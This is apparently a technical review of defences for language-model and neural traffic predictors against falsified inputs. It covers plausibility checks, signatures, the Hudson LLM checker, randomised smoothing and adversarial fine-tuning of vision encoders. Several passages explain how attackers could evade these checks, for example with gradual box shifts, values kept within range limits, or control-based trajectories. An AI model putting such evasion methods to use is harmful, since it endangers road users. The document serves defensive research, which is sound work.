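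The study also does not compare its language model with other kinds of predictors. Yang, Gao and Rao (2026), in *Problems and challenges in LLM-based intelligent traffic motion prediction under cyberattacks*, point out that language models work from patterns in data and not from physical laws of motion. This could plausibly explain the weakness, but many other neural predictors also learn from data. *DTP-Attack* (2026) describes a black-box attack that changed the intentions predicted by every trajectory predictor it was tried on. Without a test of both kinds of predictors on the same scenes, we cannot tell whether using a language model for this task makes a car easier to mislead.

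The attacker altered a single value. Someone who controls a vehicle's radio messages could falsify its speed and distance together so that they agree. Wang and Liu expect such coordinated changes to do more damage. Reasoning that compares several features might then lose its advantage, because all of them could support the same false conclusion.

Wang and Liu recommend adversarial fine-tuning and input verification but tried neither. Verification would need to compare each value with other data, such as the same vehicle's earlier reports or another sensor's reading. Rejecting impossible numbers would not stop their attack, because they designed every value in it to be plausible.

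## Checking whether reported vehicles are plausible

The 10% attack on lane-change forecasts worked because the model accepted every number in its prompt. Wang and Liu suggest redundancy checks for the values their attack targeted most often. Such plausibility checks range from fixed limits on each number to language models that look for contradictions in a scene.

### Limits, histories and second sensors

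A range check rejects values far outside those seen in ordinary traffic, such as a speed of 600 km/h. Engineers can set the limits from recorded traffic. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) measured speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration in their recordings, and set the limits at three standard deviations from the mean. They used these limits to build an attack. Whenever a false trajectory broke a limit, their program shrank the whole alteration until the trajectory was within the limits. Any attacker who can guess the limits can do the same, and Wang and Liu's 10% changes already stay within them.

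A consistency check compares the reported speed with the distance the car has covered:

$$\left| v_{reported} - \frac{p(t) - p(t-T)}{T} \right| > \tau$$

Here $p(t)$ is the car's position now, $p(t-T)$ is its position $T$ seconds ago, and $\tau$ is the tolerance. In Wang and Liu's example, a neighbouring car travels at 85.43 km/h, or 23.7 m/s. Changing that speed by 10% creates an error of 2.4 m/s, or about 4.7 metres over two seconds. A program with two seconds of the car's positions could detect the mismatch.

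The prompt gives a position history only for the car whose move the model is forecasting. That car's last two positions are 8.79 metres and 0.4 seconds apart, which gives a speed of 79.1 km/h, close to the reported 78.52 km/h. For each neighbour, the prompt gives only the present speed and distance. Any speed is compatible with any distance at a single moment, so a checker that reads only this prompt can't find the false value. Either the check has to run earlier, in the software that tracks vehicles over time, or the prompt has to include the neighbours' position histories.

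The accuracy of the check depends on $T$. If each position has a typical error of half a metre, a speed calculated from two positions 0.4 seconds apart has a typical error of 1.8 m/s, almost as large as the falsification. Over two seconds, the error falls to about 0.35 m/s, but a car braking at 2.4 m/s² ends that period travelling 2.4 m/s slower than its average. Even if its speed is reported correctly, the mismatch is the same as in the attack. The check therefore has to allow for acceleration, which an attacker may also be able to falsify.

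A second sensor avoids this problem. Radar measures speed directly, so the car can compare it with the speed a neighbour reports by radio. If the typical errors are 0.5 m/s for radar and 0.3 m/s for the radio report, the difference between them has a typical error of about 0.58 m/s. A tolerance of three times that, 1.75 m/s, would catch the 10% change but let through any change of up to about 7%. Wang and Liu tested no limit below 10%, so their results don't show how much harm a 7% change could do.

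An attacker who controls both the reported speed and the reported position can make them agree, but the false position moves away from the real car by 2.4 metres every second. If the receiving car can see the real car and tolerates a position error of one metre, the deception lasts about 0.4 seconds.

### What a digital signature proves

Vehicles that broadcast their speed and position can attach a digital signature, a code calculated from the message and a secret key. The receiver uses a matching public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key sent exactly this message. This stops one of the attacks that Wang and Liu mention, in which someone intercepts and alters a radio message, because the altered message no longer matches its signature.

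The signature does not show that the message is true. A car's owner may have tampered with its software, or someone nearby may be sending it false satellite signals. In either case, the car signs a false position with a valid key.

Misbehaviour detection tests the content of signed messages. The receiver can apply the range and consistency checks described above and others suited to radio reports. For example, two vehicles can't occupy the same space, and if a car reports that it is 40 metres ahead and nothing blocks the view, it should also appear on radar. Receivers can report a suspicious sender to a central authority, which can withdraw the certificate for the sender's key. This protects other cars from later messages, but the receiver still has to decide immediately what to do about the one it received.

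Comparing a message with the car's own sensor data is the strongest of these tests, but radio messages are most useful for vehicles the sensors cannot detect, such as one around a corner or behind a lorry. The receiver can then only check a message against the sender's earlier ones, and a careful attacker can keep them consistent. If cars also change their certificates regularly to prevent tracking, each change interrupts the message history that this check needs.

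### A language model as the checker

Fixed rules catch only the contradictions their writers anticipated. Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks*, tried using a language model to find contradictions instead. They first attacked four earlier driving agents that read scenes as text. Attacks on object detection caused a crash or traffic violation in 59% of scenarios, and attacks on object tracking did so in 72.5%. DiLu, the only one of the four that received no past frames, did worst against the detection attacks. Another agent, GPT-Driver, detected that a stop sign had changed into a speed-limit sign but still did not brake.

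Their own system, Hudson, collects the objects that the car's perception software reports and writes them out frame by frame as text. The instructions ask the model to look for three kinds of inconsistency:

- Contextual: a sign or object doesn't suit the location, such as a stop sign on a motorway.
- Spatial: a "change of vehicle or pedestrian positions is not consistent with their speed or direction".
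- Temporal: positions or labels change rapidly, or an object suddenly disappears.

If the model finds an inconsistency, it should use the earlier frames to estimate where the objects are and choose a manoeuvre accordingly. Its answer must also explain why it rejected the other manoeuvres and identify any inconsistent part of the scene.

The tests used 3,300 simulated cases, each with four frames of true data followed by three of false data. In the tracking attacks, the attacker shifts the box that marks an object's position into or out of the car's path. The table gives the results with GPT-4. A decision counts as safe if it avoids both a collision and an unnecessary stop.

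| Attack | What the false data shows | Inconsistency noticed | Safe decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | A sign or vehicle with the wrong label | 100% | 100% |
| Removal | A vehicle, stop sign or pedestrian missing | 100% | 100% |
| Creation | An extra vehicle | 96.7% | 100% |
| Creation | An extra stop sign | 90% | 13.3% |
| Creation | An extra pedestrian | 71.7% | 76.7% |
| Move-in | A pedestrian shifted into the car's path | 25.2% | 72.5% |
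| Move-in | A vehicle shifted into the car's path | 97.2% | 100% |
| Move-out | A pedestrian shifted out of the car's path | 58.8% | 92.5% |
| Move-out | A vehicle shifted out of the car's path | 48% | 45% |

The low score for false stop signs is less worrying than it looks, because GPT-4 usually doubted the sign but stopped anyway, which is reasonable when ignoring a real sign could kill someone. The move-out attack on vehicles is more serious because it is meant to make the car drive into the vehicle ahead, and GPT-4 chose a safe manoeuvre less than half the time. It is also the attack most like a falsified position report.

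Song and colleagues report safe decisions in 86.4% of all cases and in 88% of tracking cases. The second figure doesn't match their breakdown, where the safe-decision rates in the four tracking rows average 77.5%. The rows seem to have equal weight, because their detection rates average exactly the 57.3% reported for tracking. Using 77.5% for tracking lowers the overall rate to about 83%.

The instructions made a large difference. Without them, GPT-4 made a safe decision in only 48 of 330 cases and called none of the attacked scenes inconsistent. The rate of safe decisions also rose for both detection and tracking attacks as the number of honest past frames increased from one to four. In one case, the attacker removed a pedestrian from a rainy school zone, and GPT-4 chose correctly with four honest frames but not with one.

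In 100 scenes with no attack, GPT-4 always chose a safe manoeuvre, though in ten of them it slowed down unnecessarily. It wrongly flagged seven scenes as inconsistent. In five of these the road was empty, and in the other two a simulator bug had changed a vehicle's identification number. With so few scenes, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 3% to 14%.

Two smaller open models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-1.1-7B, made safe decisions in 73.9% and 80% of attacks. They matched GPT-4 on the detection attacks but did worse on tracking. The false-alarm test covered only GPT-4, so some of the smaller models' safe decisions may have come from excessive caution.

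The models were too slow for real-time use. GPT-4 took 11.8 seconds per answer on average, and Gemma took 2.4 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 160 metres in 11.8 seconds. Newer models may well be faster and more accurate, so these figures are best treated as a 2024 baseline.

The study did not include an attack designed against the checker. The team excluded models that read images because an adaptive attacker could target them directly, and argued that a text-based agent is safer because the attacker can change values in the prompt but can't insert instructions. But the 10% attack needed only a changed value. In Hudson's test attacks, an object abruptly vanished, appeared or jumped between consecutive frames, which is what Hudson's temporal instruction describes. An attacker who knew the instructions could instead move a vehicle's box gradually, at a speed that matches its reported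 motion. An attack lasting longer than seven frames would also leave no unaltered frames in the prompt for comparison.

### Attacks that obey the laws of motion

A gradual attack has to look like real driving. Whether a check can tell the difference depends partly on how often it receives positions. If an attacker shifts one position by $\delta$ along the road and leaves the positions before and after it unchanged, the acceleration calculated from the three points changes by

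$$\Delta a = \frac{2\delta}{\Delta t^2}$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time between positions. *DTP-Attack* made a predictor misread a vehicle's intention in 41% to 81% of cases with shifts below 0.45 metres. Its datasets are usually sampled twice a second. At that rate, a 0.45-metre shift in one position changes the apparent acceleration by 3.6 m/s², about as much as firm braking. At ten positions a second it would be 90 m/s², which no road car can reach.

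Frequent sampling also magnifies ordinary measurement errors. At ten positions a second, a 5-centimetre error looks like an acceleration of 10 m/s². A practical filter has to smooth the positions first, which can also remove part of the attack.

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) designed an attack that avoids impossible accelerations altogether. It alters the car's controls and leaves a model of vehicle motion to work out the positions:

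$$v_{t+1} = v_t + a_t\,\Delta t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + v_t\,\kappa_t\,\Delta t$$

Here $v$ is speed, $a$ is acceleration, $\theta$ is heading and $\kappa$ is curvature, the inverse of the turning radius. The attacker may change the acceleration by up to 2 m/s² and the curvature by up to 0.05 per metre at each step, and the car must stay within 0.9 metres of its original path. Within those limits, the attack follows the predictor's gradient for 100 rounds. A stricter version also limits changes to the car's future path, so that the car can still complete its manoeuvre.

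They tested it on Trajectron++, a widely used predictor that has no language model, in 1,024 left turns recorded in a driving simulator. The predictor received 1.2 seconds of movement and forecast the next 1.2 seconds. For comparison, they ran an attack that moves positions freely and another that uses the statistical limits of Zhang and colleagues. In all the attacks below, they tried to maximise the average displacement error.

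| Attack | Average forecast error | Average acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| Moves positions freely | 4.05 m | 53.4 m/s² |
| Moves positions within statistical limits | 3.07 m | 49.4 m/s² |
| Changes the controls | 1.03 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Changes the controls, future path also limited | 0.25 m | 0.9 m/s² |

The statistical limits barely helped, probably because the recordings include several crashes, and extreme values in the data widen the permitted range. A range filter calibrated on those recordings could let through movements that no car can make.

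The table also gives a rough idea of how much a good physical check could help. Forcing the attacker to obey the laws of motion cut the forecast error by about three quarters, from 4.05 to 1.03 metres, which was still nine times the error without an attack. These results cover one predictor and one type of turn, and nobody has run the same comparison on a language model.

Schumann and colleagues argue that simple filters would catch the position attacks but not the ones that change the controls. The claim about control attacks is plausible, but they didn't test it. An acceleration of 1.7 m/s² is normal driving, but it is more than three times the average for these turns, so a detector based on how people usually drive at this junction might flag it.

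They also tried to hide a coming collision from the predictor. About 72% of the altered paths led to a crash, while the forecasts stayed close to those for the unaltered path. The largest shift in the observed movement averaged only 7 centimetres. In effect, the car drove normally and then turned into the other vehicle's path. Checks on past data cannot rule this out, and only a safety margin in the planned manoeuvre would help.

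### Detectors trained on trajectories

Zhang and colleagues noticed that their adversarial trajectories changed acceleration unusually often, and proposed two detectors based on this pattern. One flags a trajectory if the variance of its acceleration exceeds a threshold. The other is a support vector machine, a classifier trained to separate normal from adversarial trajectories using the size and direction of their acceleration. If a detector flags a trajectory, the software smooths it before making a forecast. Both detectors rely on a pattern produced by one attack, and an attacker could try to avoid it by penalizing uneven acceleration when searching for adversarial trajectories.

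Later detectors learn a broader description of normal driving. *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories* (2023) proposes two. One trains on labelled examples to place normal and anomalous trajectories far apart in the model's internal representation. The other learns, without labels, to compress and reconstruct trajectories using information about driving behaviour, so an unusual trajectory should stand out. Labelled training suits known attacks. The unlabelled method has a better chance of catching new ones, but it may also flag honest drivers who drive unusually.

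Fan and colleagues published another unsupervised detector in 2024. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a rare defence in a largely unexplored area, but does not report its detection or false-alarm rates. The 2025 study did not test its attack against such detectors and leaves this to future work.

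A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of adversarial trajectories and wrongly flags 1% of benign ones. If one trajectory in 100,000 is adversarial, there will be about a thousand false alarms for every attack caught. A car can't brake hard at every alarm, so its response has to be mild enough to repeat often.

### The room that remains

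Plausibility checks work best against false reports, especially when an independent sensor can detect the same vehicle. They limit how far a reported value can be from the truth and how long the deception can last. They are much weaker when the reported movement is real. In Zhang and colleagues' attack, someone actually drives the misleading trajectory, so the readings from every sensor agree and the speed matches the positions. That attack changed the forecast by more than half a lane width in 62.2% of cases, while the car stayed within a metre of its original path.

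Responding to an alarm by deleting every suspicious vehicle from the prompt can also create a new weakness, because an attacker can get a real car deleted by sending false data about it. A safer response is to keep the vehicle, estimate its position from the last trusted data and widen the uncertainty around it, much as Hudson's instructions suggest. The estimate becomes less reliable the longer the attack lasts.

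The most useful missing experiment for language-model predictors is to add a consistency check to Wang and Liu's setup and let the attacker search only among changes that pass it. Repeating this with several tolerances would show how much accuracy the check protects at each tolerance and how often it flags legitimate traffic.

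## Averaging predictions over noisy copies of the input

Plausibility checks cannot detect an attack when the attacker actually drives the misleading path. Randomised smoothing may still help, because it does not rely on distinguishing false movement from real movement. The software adds random noise to many copies of the recorded movement, makes a forecast from each copy and averages the forecasts. An attack that depends on a few exact values then tends to fail in most of the copies.

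### How averaging limits a small change

If $f$ is the predictor and $x$ is the recorded movement, the smoothed predictor is

$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}[f(x+\varepsilon)] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x+\varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the typical size of the noise and $N$ is the number of copies. The method works on an existing predictor without retraining it.

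A hypothetical example shows the benefit and the drawback of smoothing. Suppose a crude predictor uses only a neighbouring car's distance from the middle of its lane. It forecasts no sideways movement if that distance is below 0.5 metres, and a full lane change of 3.5 metres otherwise. The car is 0.45 metres from the middle and will stay in its lane, but an attacker makes the distance look like 0.55 metres. Without smoothing, the forecast jumps from 0 to 3.5 metres.

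With noise of $\sigma = 0.25$ metres, 42% of the copies of the true value and 58% of the copies of the false one are above the threshold. The averaged forecasts are 1.47 and 2.03 metres, so the attack moves the forecast by little more than half a metre. However, the forecast without an attack, which was correct before smoothing, is now wrong by 1.47 metres and puts the car between two lanes, where people rarely drive. Smoothing adds the most error in borderline scenes like this one. When a car is in the middle of its lane, only 2% of its copies cross the threshold, so the forecast barely changes.

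The average also varies randomly from one run to the next. In this example, with 20 copies, it typically varies by about 0.39 metres, not much less than the shift the attack causes.

### What a certified bound guarantees

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, apply a known mathematical bound to smoothed forecasts. If every output of $f$ lies between $l$ and $u$, and the attacker changes the input by $r$ with a total size of at most $R$, then

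$$l + (u-l)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\eta - R}{\sigma}\right) \le g(x+r) \le l + (u-l)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\eta + R}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \eta = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{g(x)-l}{u-l}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. In the example, $l$ is 0, $u$ is 3.5 and $R$ is 0.1 metres, so the forecast must stay between 0.96 and 2.03 metres. The attack already reaches the upper limit, and no cleverer attack of the same size could push the forecast further.

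The bound covers every change up to $R$, including attacks nobody has invented, whereas a measured improvement covers only the attacks that the testers tried. The bound also holds whatever happens inside $f$. But it only limits how far the forecast can move, so a forecast that is 1.47 metres wrong to begin with can still have a valid bound.

The permitted change to each position can also be smaller than $R$, because $R$ limits the change to the whole history, measured with the $p = 2$ norm. Bahari and colleagues forecast pedestrians' paths from nine past positions with $R = 0.1$ metres. An attacker who shifts all nine equally may move each by at most 3.3 centimetres.

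The researchers mostly used the median of 100 forecasts, because a few wild forecasts can shift the mean a lot. With $\sigma = 0.2$ metres, for example, the certified range for each coordinate runs from the 31st to the 69th percentile of the forecasts. For the EqMotion predictor, smoothing raised the average error at the end of the forecast only from 1.12 to 1.14 metres. The error was 2.07 metres when measured at the worst point within the certified range. The researchers also attacked the smoothed predictor, and its forecasts stayed inside the certified range.

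A useful certificate can require far more copies. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, ask a yes-or-no question about each noisy copy: is the best forecast within a chosen distance of the true path? If the probability of a yes is at least $p$, the smoothed answer stays yes for every change up to

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Software has to estimate $p$ from a sample, and the calculation requires 99.9% confidence in the estimate. Even if all 10,000 copies pass, $R$ can be no larger than about $3.2\sigma$. With 20 copies that all pass, $R$ would be $0.55\sigma$, and a single failure would reduce it to about $0.31\sigma$. The calculation also uses the pedestrian's true future path, so it can certify test scenes but not a forecast in traffic.

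### Two vehicle predictors, with and without noise

Schumann and colleagues (2026) measured improvements from smoothing and left certificates to later work. They studied vehicles, using two predictors, Trajectron++ and ADAPT, neither of which is a language model. Bahari and colleagues had applied smoothing to pedestrian trajectory prediction two years earlier, although Schumann and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier work applying it to trajectory prediction.

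One dataset, L-GAP, contains the simulated left turns described in the previous section. The other, rounD, contains drone recordings of German roundabouts, where the attacker's car tries to enter in front of the automated one. The attack comes from *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, 2025). It alters the car's controls so that the movement stays physically possible. The attacker's path could differ from the original by up to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 metre.

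The defence made 20 noisy copies of the input for each prediction, adding noise to either the recorded positions or the controls. Position noise shifts each recorded position independently. Control noise changes the acceleration and steering, then recalculates the path, and is sized to make the positions vary by a similar amount. The difference matters at short intervals. When positions are 0.1 seconds apart, independent position noise of 0.25 metres implies random accelerations of about 61 m/s². Control noise that produces similar variation over twelve positions is about 1 m/s², which a real car can achieve.

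On rounD, the team also trained versions of each predictor on noisy data. Each pass through the data used one copy of each training example with fresh noise added, so training took about as much computation as it did without noise.

The table gives a selection of the results. Each cell shows the average displacement error in metres without smoothing and then with it.

| Predictor and data | Noise | No attack | 0.25 m limit | 1 m limit |
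|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT, L-GAP | Controls, 0.25 m | 1.17 → 1.16 | 1.87 → 1.51 | 2.95 → 1.43 |
| ADAPT, rounD | Controls, 0.25 m | 0.54 → 0.49 | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.75 → 0.57 |
| ADAPT, rounD | Positions, 0.25 m | 0.54 → 1.50 | 0.66 → 1.58 | 0.75 → 1.64 |
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | Positions, 0.25 m | 0.47 → 0.47 | 0.66 → 0.64 | 2.06 → 2.02 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | Positions, 0.25 m | 0.12 → 0.34 | 4.99 → 1.41 | 6.34 → 2.71 |
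| Trajectron++, rounD | Controls, 0.25 m, also in training | 0.12 → 0.38 | 4.99 → 0.49 | 6.34 → 1.10 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | Controls, 1 m | 0.12 → 0.79 | 4.99 → 10.60 | 6.34 → 10.09 |

Adding a small amount of control noise barely harms ADAPT's forecasts on unattacked inputs, and on rounD it even improves them. On L-GAP, it halves the error under the strongest attack. ADAPT does badly with position noise, probably because the noisy histories contain movements no car can make. Trajectron++ on L-GAP makes a negligible gain of 1% to 4% from its best consistent setting.

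The largest gain is for Trajectron++ on rounD, where training with noise cuts the error under attack by about 90% at the smallest limit. It also raises the error without an attack from 0.116 to 0.376 metres. Judged by these averages alone, smoothing would reduce error overall only if more than about 5% of trajectories were adversarial. A lower threshold may be reasonable, since an extra 26 centimetres of error is usually harmless, while five metres can cause a crash.

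According to the abstract, smoothing consistently improves robustness "without compromising accuracy in non-adversarial settings". The body of the paper reports an exception for Trajectron++ on rounD, where all twelve smoothed versions more than doubled the error when there was no attack.

"Consistently" also needs qualifying. Across all the settings in the study, smoothing lowered the error in 56 of the 108 comparisons under attack, just over half. The claim holds with position noise of 0.25 metres for Trajectron++ and control noise of 0.25 metres for ADAPT, but Schumann and colleagues identified those settings from the same results they used to support the claim. A developer with a new predictor would have to attack it first to find a good setting, and a bad choice could double the damage, as the last row of the table shows.

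### Did the attack take the averaging into account?

The paper describes a white-box attack that follows the gradient of "the prediction model" but does not mention averaging that gradient over the noise, which an attack on a randomised defence needs to do.

The results suggest that the attack was optimised against the predictor without smoothing. For ADAPT on L-GAP with control noise of 0.25 metres, the error fell from 1.56 to 1.43 metres when the attack's limit rose from 0.5 to 1 metre. As with Wang and Liu's 10% and 20% limits, a thorough search against the smoothed model should not do less damage under a looser limit. In other settings, the attack improved the forecasts. With position noise of 1 metre, ADAPT's error on L-GAP was 6.58 metres without an attack and 5.72 metres under the strongest one. The search starts from the unaltered trajectory and tries to increase the error, so it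 should rarely lower the error of the model it targets. Randomness in the 20 copies could explain small reversals but probably not one this large.

The same pattern appears when an attack made for one model is used on another. In *STEP*, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of attack on rounD and tested each set of altered trajectories on several predictors. Some trajectories made to mislead a predictor called AutoBot slightly improved ADAPT's forecasts, reducing the error from 1.74 to 1.62 metres. The researchers suggest that generating the attack also smooths the trajectories, which may suit ADAPT.

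If the attack did ignore the averaging, the improvements apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, and an adaptive attacker may do more damage. The missing test against an adaptive attacker would take a manageable amount of compute for predictors of this size. The 2025 attack ran for 100 rounds, so averaging over 20 copies in each round would take 2,000 forecasts per scene.

The results in *STEP* also make it unclear what the attack exploits. On rounD, the error of the Wayformer predictor rose from 1.36 to 10.18 metres when the attacker could move its path by up to 0.25 metres, and only to 10.23 metres when the limit was 1 metre. Attacks made for AutoBot increased Wayformer's error almost as much. The team could not compute an attack on a fourth predictor, FJMP, but attacks made for other models raised its error from 2.02 to about 12.6 metres.

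The damage is almost the same whatever the target or the limit, which suggests that these predictors react badly to almost any change in the recorded path. Trajectron++ on rounD may have the same weakness, since its error jumps from 0.12 to 4.99 metres at the smallest limit. If this explanation is right, training with noise would help mainly by making the predictor less sensitive to its exact inputs. That would be useful on the road, where measurements are noisy anyway, but it is a weaker claim than resistance to an adversary. Neither study reports results for random changes of the same size, which would show whether the predictors are sensitive to changes in general or mainly to adversarial ones.

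### Smoothing a language-model predictor

None of these experiments tests a language model that forecasts traffic, so applying the results to Wang and Liu's Llama 2 predictor is an inference.

The guarantee still holds when the numbers are written as text, even if the model reacts unevenly to particular digits. The software can add noise to a speed of 85.43 km/h and write the result into the prompt as "83.91", because every step after the noise is added counts as part of $f$. The noise needs a separate scale for each kind of value, because one $\sigma$ cannot suit both speeds and distances.

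The outputs are harder to combine. If the model predicts a left lane change for some copies and staying in the lane for others, averaging the predicted positions gives a path between the lanes. The software could instead choose the most common label, then take a typical path from the predictions with that label. The formula for $R$ would cover the choice of label, but the selected path would need a separate guarantee.

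Wang and Liu found that random 10% changes to one value barely affected the predictor, which suggests that moderate noise might reduce accuracy only slightly. But smoothing changes every value at once, which could reduce accuracy more. It also adds noise to the attacker's value, because the software doesn't have the true one. Most noisy copies will avoid the misleading values if these are just a few exact numbers, but if the model responds to a threshold, many copies will stay on the wrong side of it.

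In the earlier example, the attacker cuts the left-front car's speed from 85.43 to 76.9 km/h, below the 78.52 km/h threshold for "free". With noise of 5 km/h, about 92% of the copies of the true speed would count as free, but only about 37% of the copies of the false speed would, so a majority vote on that line would still produce the result the attacker wanted.

Certifying the label against this attack, which changes the speed by about 8.5 km/h, would take a lot of noise or a lot of copies. With 20 copies that all agreed, the noise would have to be about 16 km/h, which would blur most differences between neighbouring cars. With 10,000 unanimous copies, noise of 2.7 km/h would be enough, but processing them at LC-LLM's rate of about 0.8 seconds per scene would take more than two hours.

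At that rate, even 20 copies would take about 16 seconds, and the forecast covers only the next four seconds. Bahari and colleagues processed 100 copies in under 0.1 seconds on one graphics card, but their predictors are far smaller. Running a 13-billion-parameter model on the copies in parallel would save time but not computation. A smaller distilled model would make smoothing more practical. It would also make it easier to test Wang and Liu's attack against the vote itself, which requires 1,000 forecasts per scene (50 queries with 20 copies each).

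## Adversarial fine-tuning of vision encoders and driving policies

Training on noisy copies of the data greatly reduced Trajectron++'s error under attack on one dataset. But random noise rarely produces the most harmful values, so the training data may never include the inputs an attacker would choose. Adversarial fine-tuning searches for those inputs and trains the model on them. Because the protection is in the model's parameters, it adds no delay during driving, and there is no separate detector for an attacker to evade.

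### Training against the worst permitted change

The method solves two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the model $f$, and the other symbols keep their earlier meanings. The inner step attacks the current model, using the same small gradient steps as the ten-round attack on CLIP. The outer step then adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on the attacked image. The attack must be run again for each batch of images, because a change that misled the model before an update may have no effect afterward.

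The search slows training. Each search step requires a forward and a backward pass through the model, which is about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with $K$ search steps takes roughly $K+1$ times as long. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that two standard methods with $K = 10$ took 48 and 50 hours for 20,000 training steps on four data-centre graphics cards. Dividing by 11 suggests that the same fine-tuning without attacks would take less than five hours.

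A ten-step search finds only an approximate worst case, and an attacker can search for much longer. Adversarial fine-tuning therefore lacks the kind of guarantee that randomised smoothing can offer, and its effectiveness has to be measured by testing.

Adversarially fine-tuning the full model takes a lot of compute, so many researchers harden only the vision encoder, which is far smaller than the language model it feeds. Others avoid retraining and correct the prompt instead.

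### Two targets for a vision encoder

The two best-known encoder methods differ in what they count as a correct answer. Mao and colleagues proposed TeCoA in 2022. It uses CLIP's ability to compare an image with captions such as "This is a photo of a dog". If $f_\theta(x)$ is the image's vector and $t_c$ is the vector of the caption for class $c$, CLIP's probability for that class is

$$p_c(x) = \frac{\exp(\cos(f_\theta(x), t_c))}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(f_\theta(x), t_j))}$$

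TeCoA trains the encoder to keep the probability of the correct caption $y$ high under attack:

$$\theta_{TeCoA} = \arg\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} -\log p_y(x+\delta)$$

This objective depends only on how close the image is to the captions in the training set. The encoder can discard any detail that doesn't help separate those captions, such as the position or number of objects. A language model that uses the same vectors may need that detail.

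Schlarmann and colleagues removed the captions in 2024. Their method, FARE, keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $f_{org}$, and trains the new one to reproduce its output for the unaltered image:

$$\theta_{FARE} = \arg\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \|f_\theta(x+\delta) - f_{org}(x)\|_2^2$$

The objective also limits how far the encoder drifts on clean images. Making no change at all is one of the permitted changes, so the drift on a clean image can never exceed the maximum that training is reducing:

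$$\|f_\theta(x) - f_{org}(x)\|_2^2 \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \|f_\theta(x+\delta) - f_{org}(x)\|_2^2$$

A language model trained on the original encoder's vectors should still work with those from the hardened encoder, so developers can swap the hardened encoder into an existing VLM without retraining the rest. The images used to train the hardened encoder need no labels.

Nguyen and colleagues' method, CARE, combines the two. It trains one encoder on each objective, adds a loss that keeps their outputs on clean images similar, and builds a third encoder whose parameters slowly follow the average of theirs. Training took 83 hours, and only the third encoder is used afterwards.

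All three methods were tested on the large version of CLIP's encoder. The first number in each table cell is accuracy on ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used for training, and the second is average accuracy over 13 other datasets. The attacks ran against the hardened encoders themselves, so the attacker knew the defence.

| Encoder | Limit in training | No attack (%) | Attack at 2/255 (%) | Attack at 4/255 (%) |
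|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 74.9 / 73.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 80.2 / 60.0 | 62.3 / 43.6 | 37.3 / 27.0 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 74.2 / 67.0 | 46.1 / 43.1 | 16.6 / 20.5 |
| CARE | 2/255 | 80.7 / 63.6 | 64.2 / 48.1 | 40.3 / 30.3 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 75.2 / 54.2 | 60.6 / 42.3 | 44.3 / 31.9 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 70.4 / 61.1 | 52.4 / 45.9 | 33.3 / 32.4 |
| CARE | 4/255 | 78.1 / 62.2 | 64.5 / 47.7 | 47.1 / 34.5 |

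TeCoA's clean accuracy rises above the original model's on ImageNet because it trains on ImageNet's labels, but falls by 13 points on the other datasets. Road scenes also differ from ImageNet photographs, so the second number in each cell is probably the better guide for a driving model.

The averages also don't show large losses on individual datasets. On unattacked satellite photographs, the original encoder scored 62.6%, while all three encoders trained at 2/255 scored about 26%. CARE's lead depends on the size of the encoder. With a smaller version of CLIP and a limit of 4/255, CARE scored 25.4% on attacked ImageNet pictures, below TeCoA's 28.6%.

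### Hardened encoders inside a vision-language model

Testing an encoder with a language model attached is more informative for driving, because a driving VLM doesn't choose between captions. Nguyen and colleagues put their encoders into LLaVA 1.5, a general-purpose VLM with 7 billion parameters, and left its language model unchanged, as did Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026) in *AdPO*.

AdPO borrows from preference optimisation, a way of training language models on pairs of better and worse answers. Liu and colleagues ask a small VLM what an image shows, once with the clean image $x$ and once with an attacked version $x_{adv}$. The answer to the clean image, $y_w$, is the preferred one, and the answer to the attacked image, $y_l$, is the rejected one. The first part of the loss is

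$$L_1 = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x_{adv})}{\pi_{ref}(y_l\mid x_{adv})}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, $\pi_{ref}$ is the original model's probability, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely for the clean image or the rejected answer becomes less likely for the attacked one. This leaves open what the model should answer for the attacked image, so a second part raises the probability of $y_w$ there. Only the vision encoder's parameters change.

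The small VLM's language model has 450 million parameters, which keeps compute requirements low. The hardened encoder is then transferred to the larger model, which was not used in its training.

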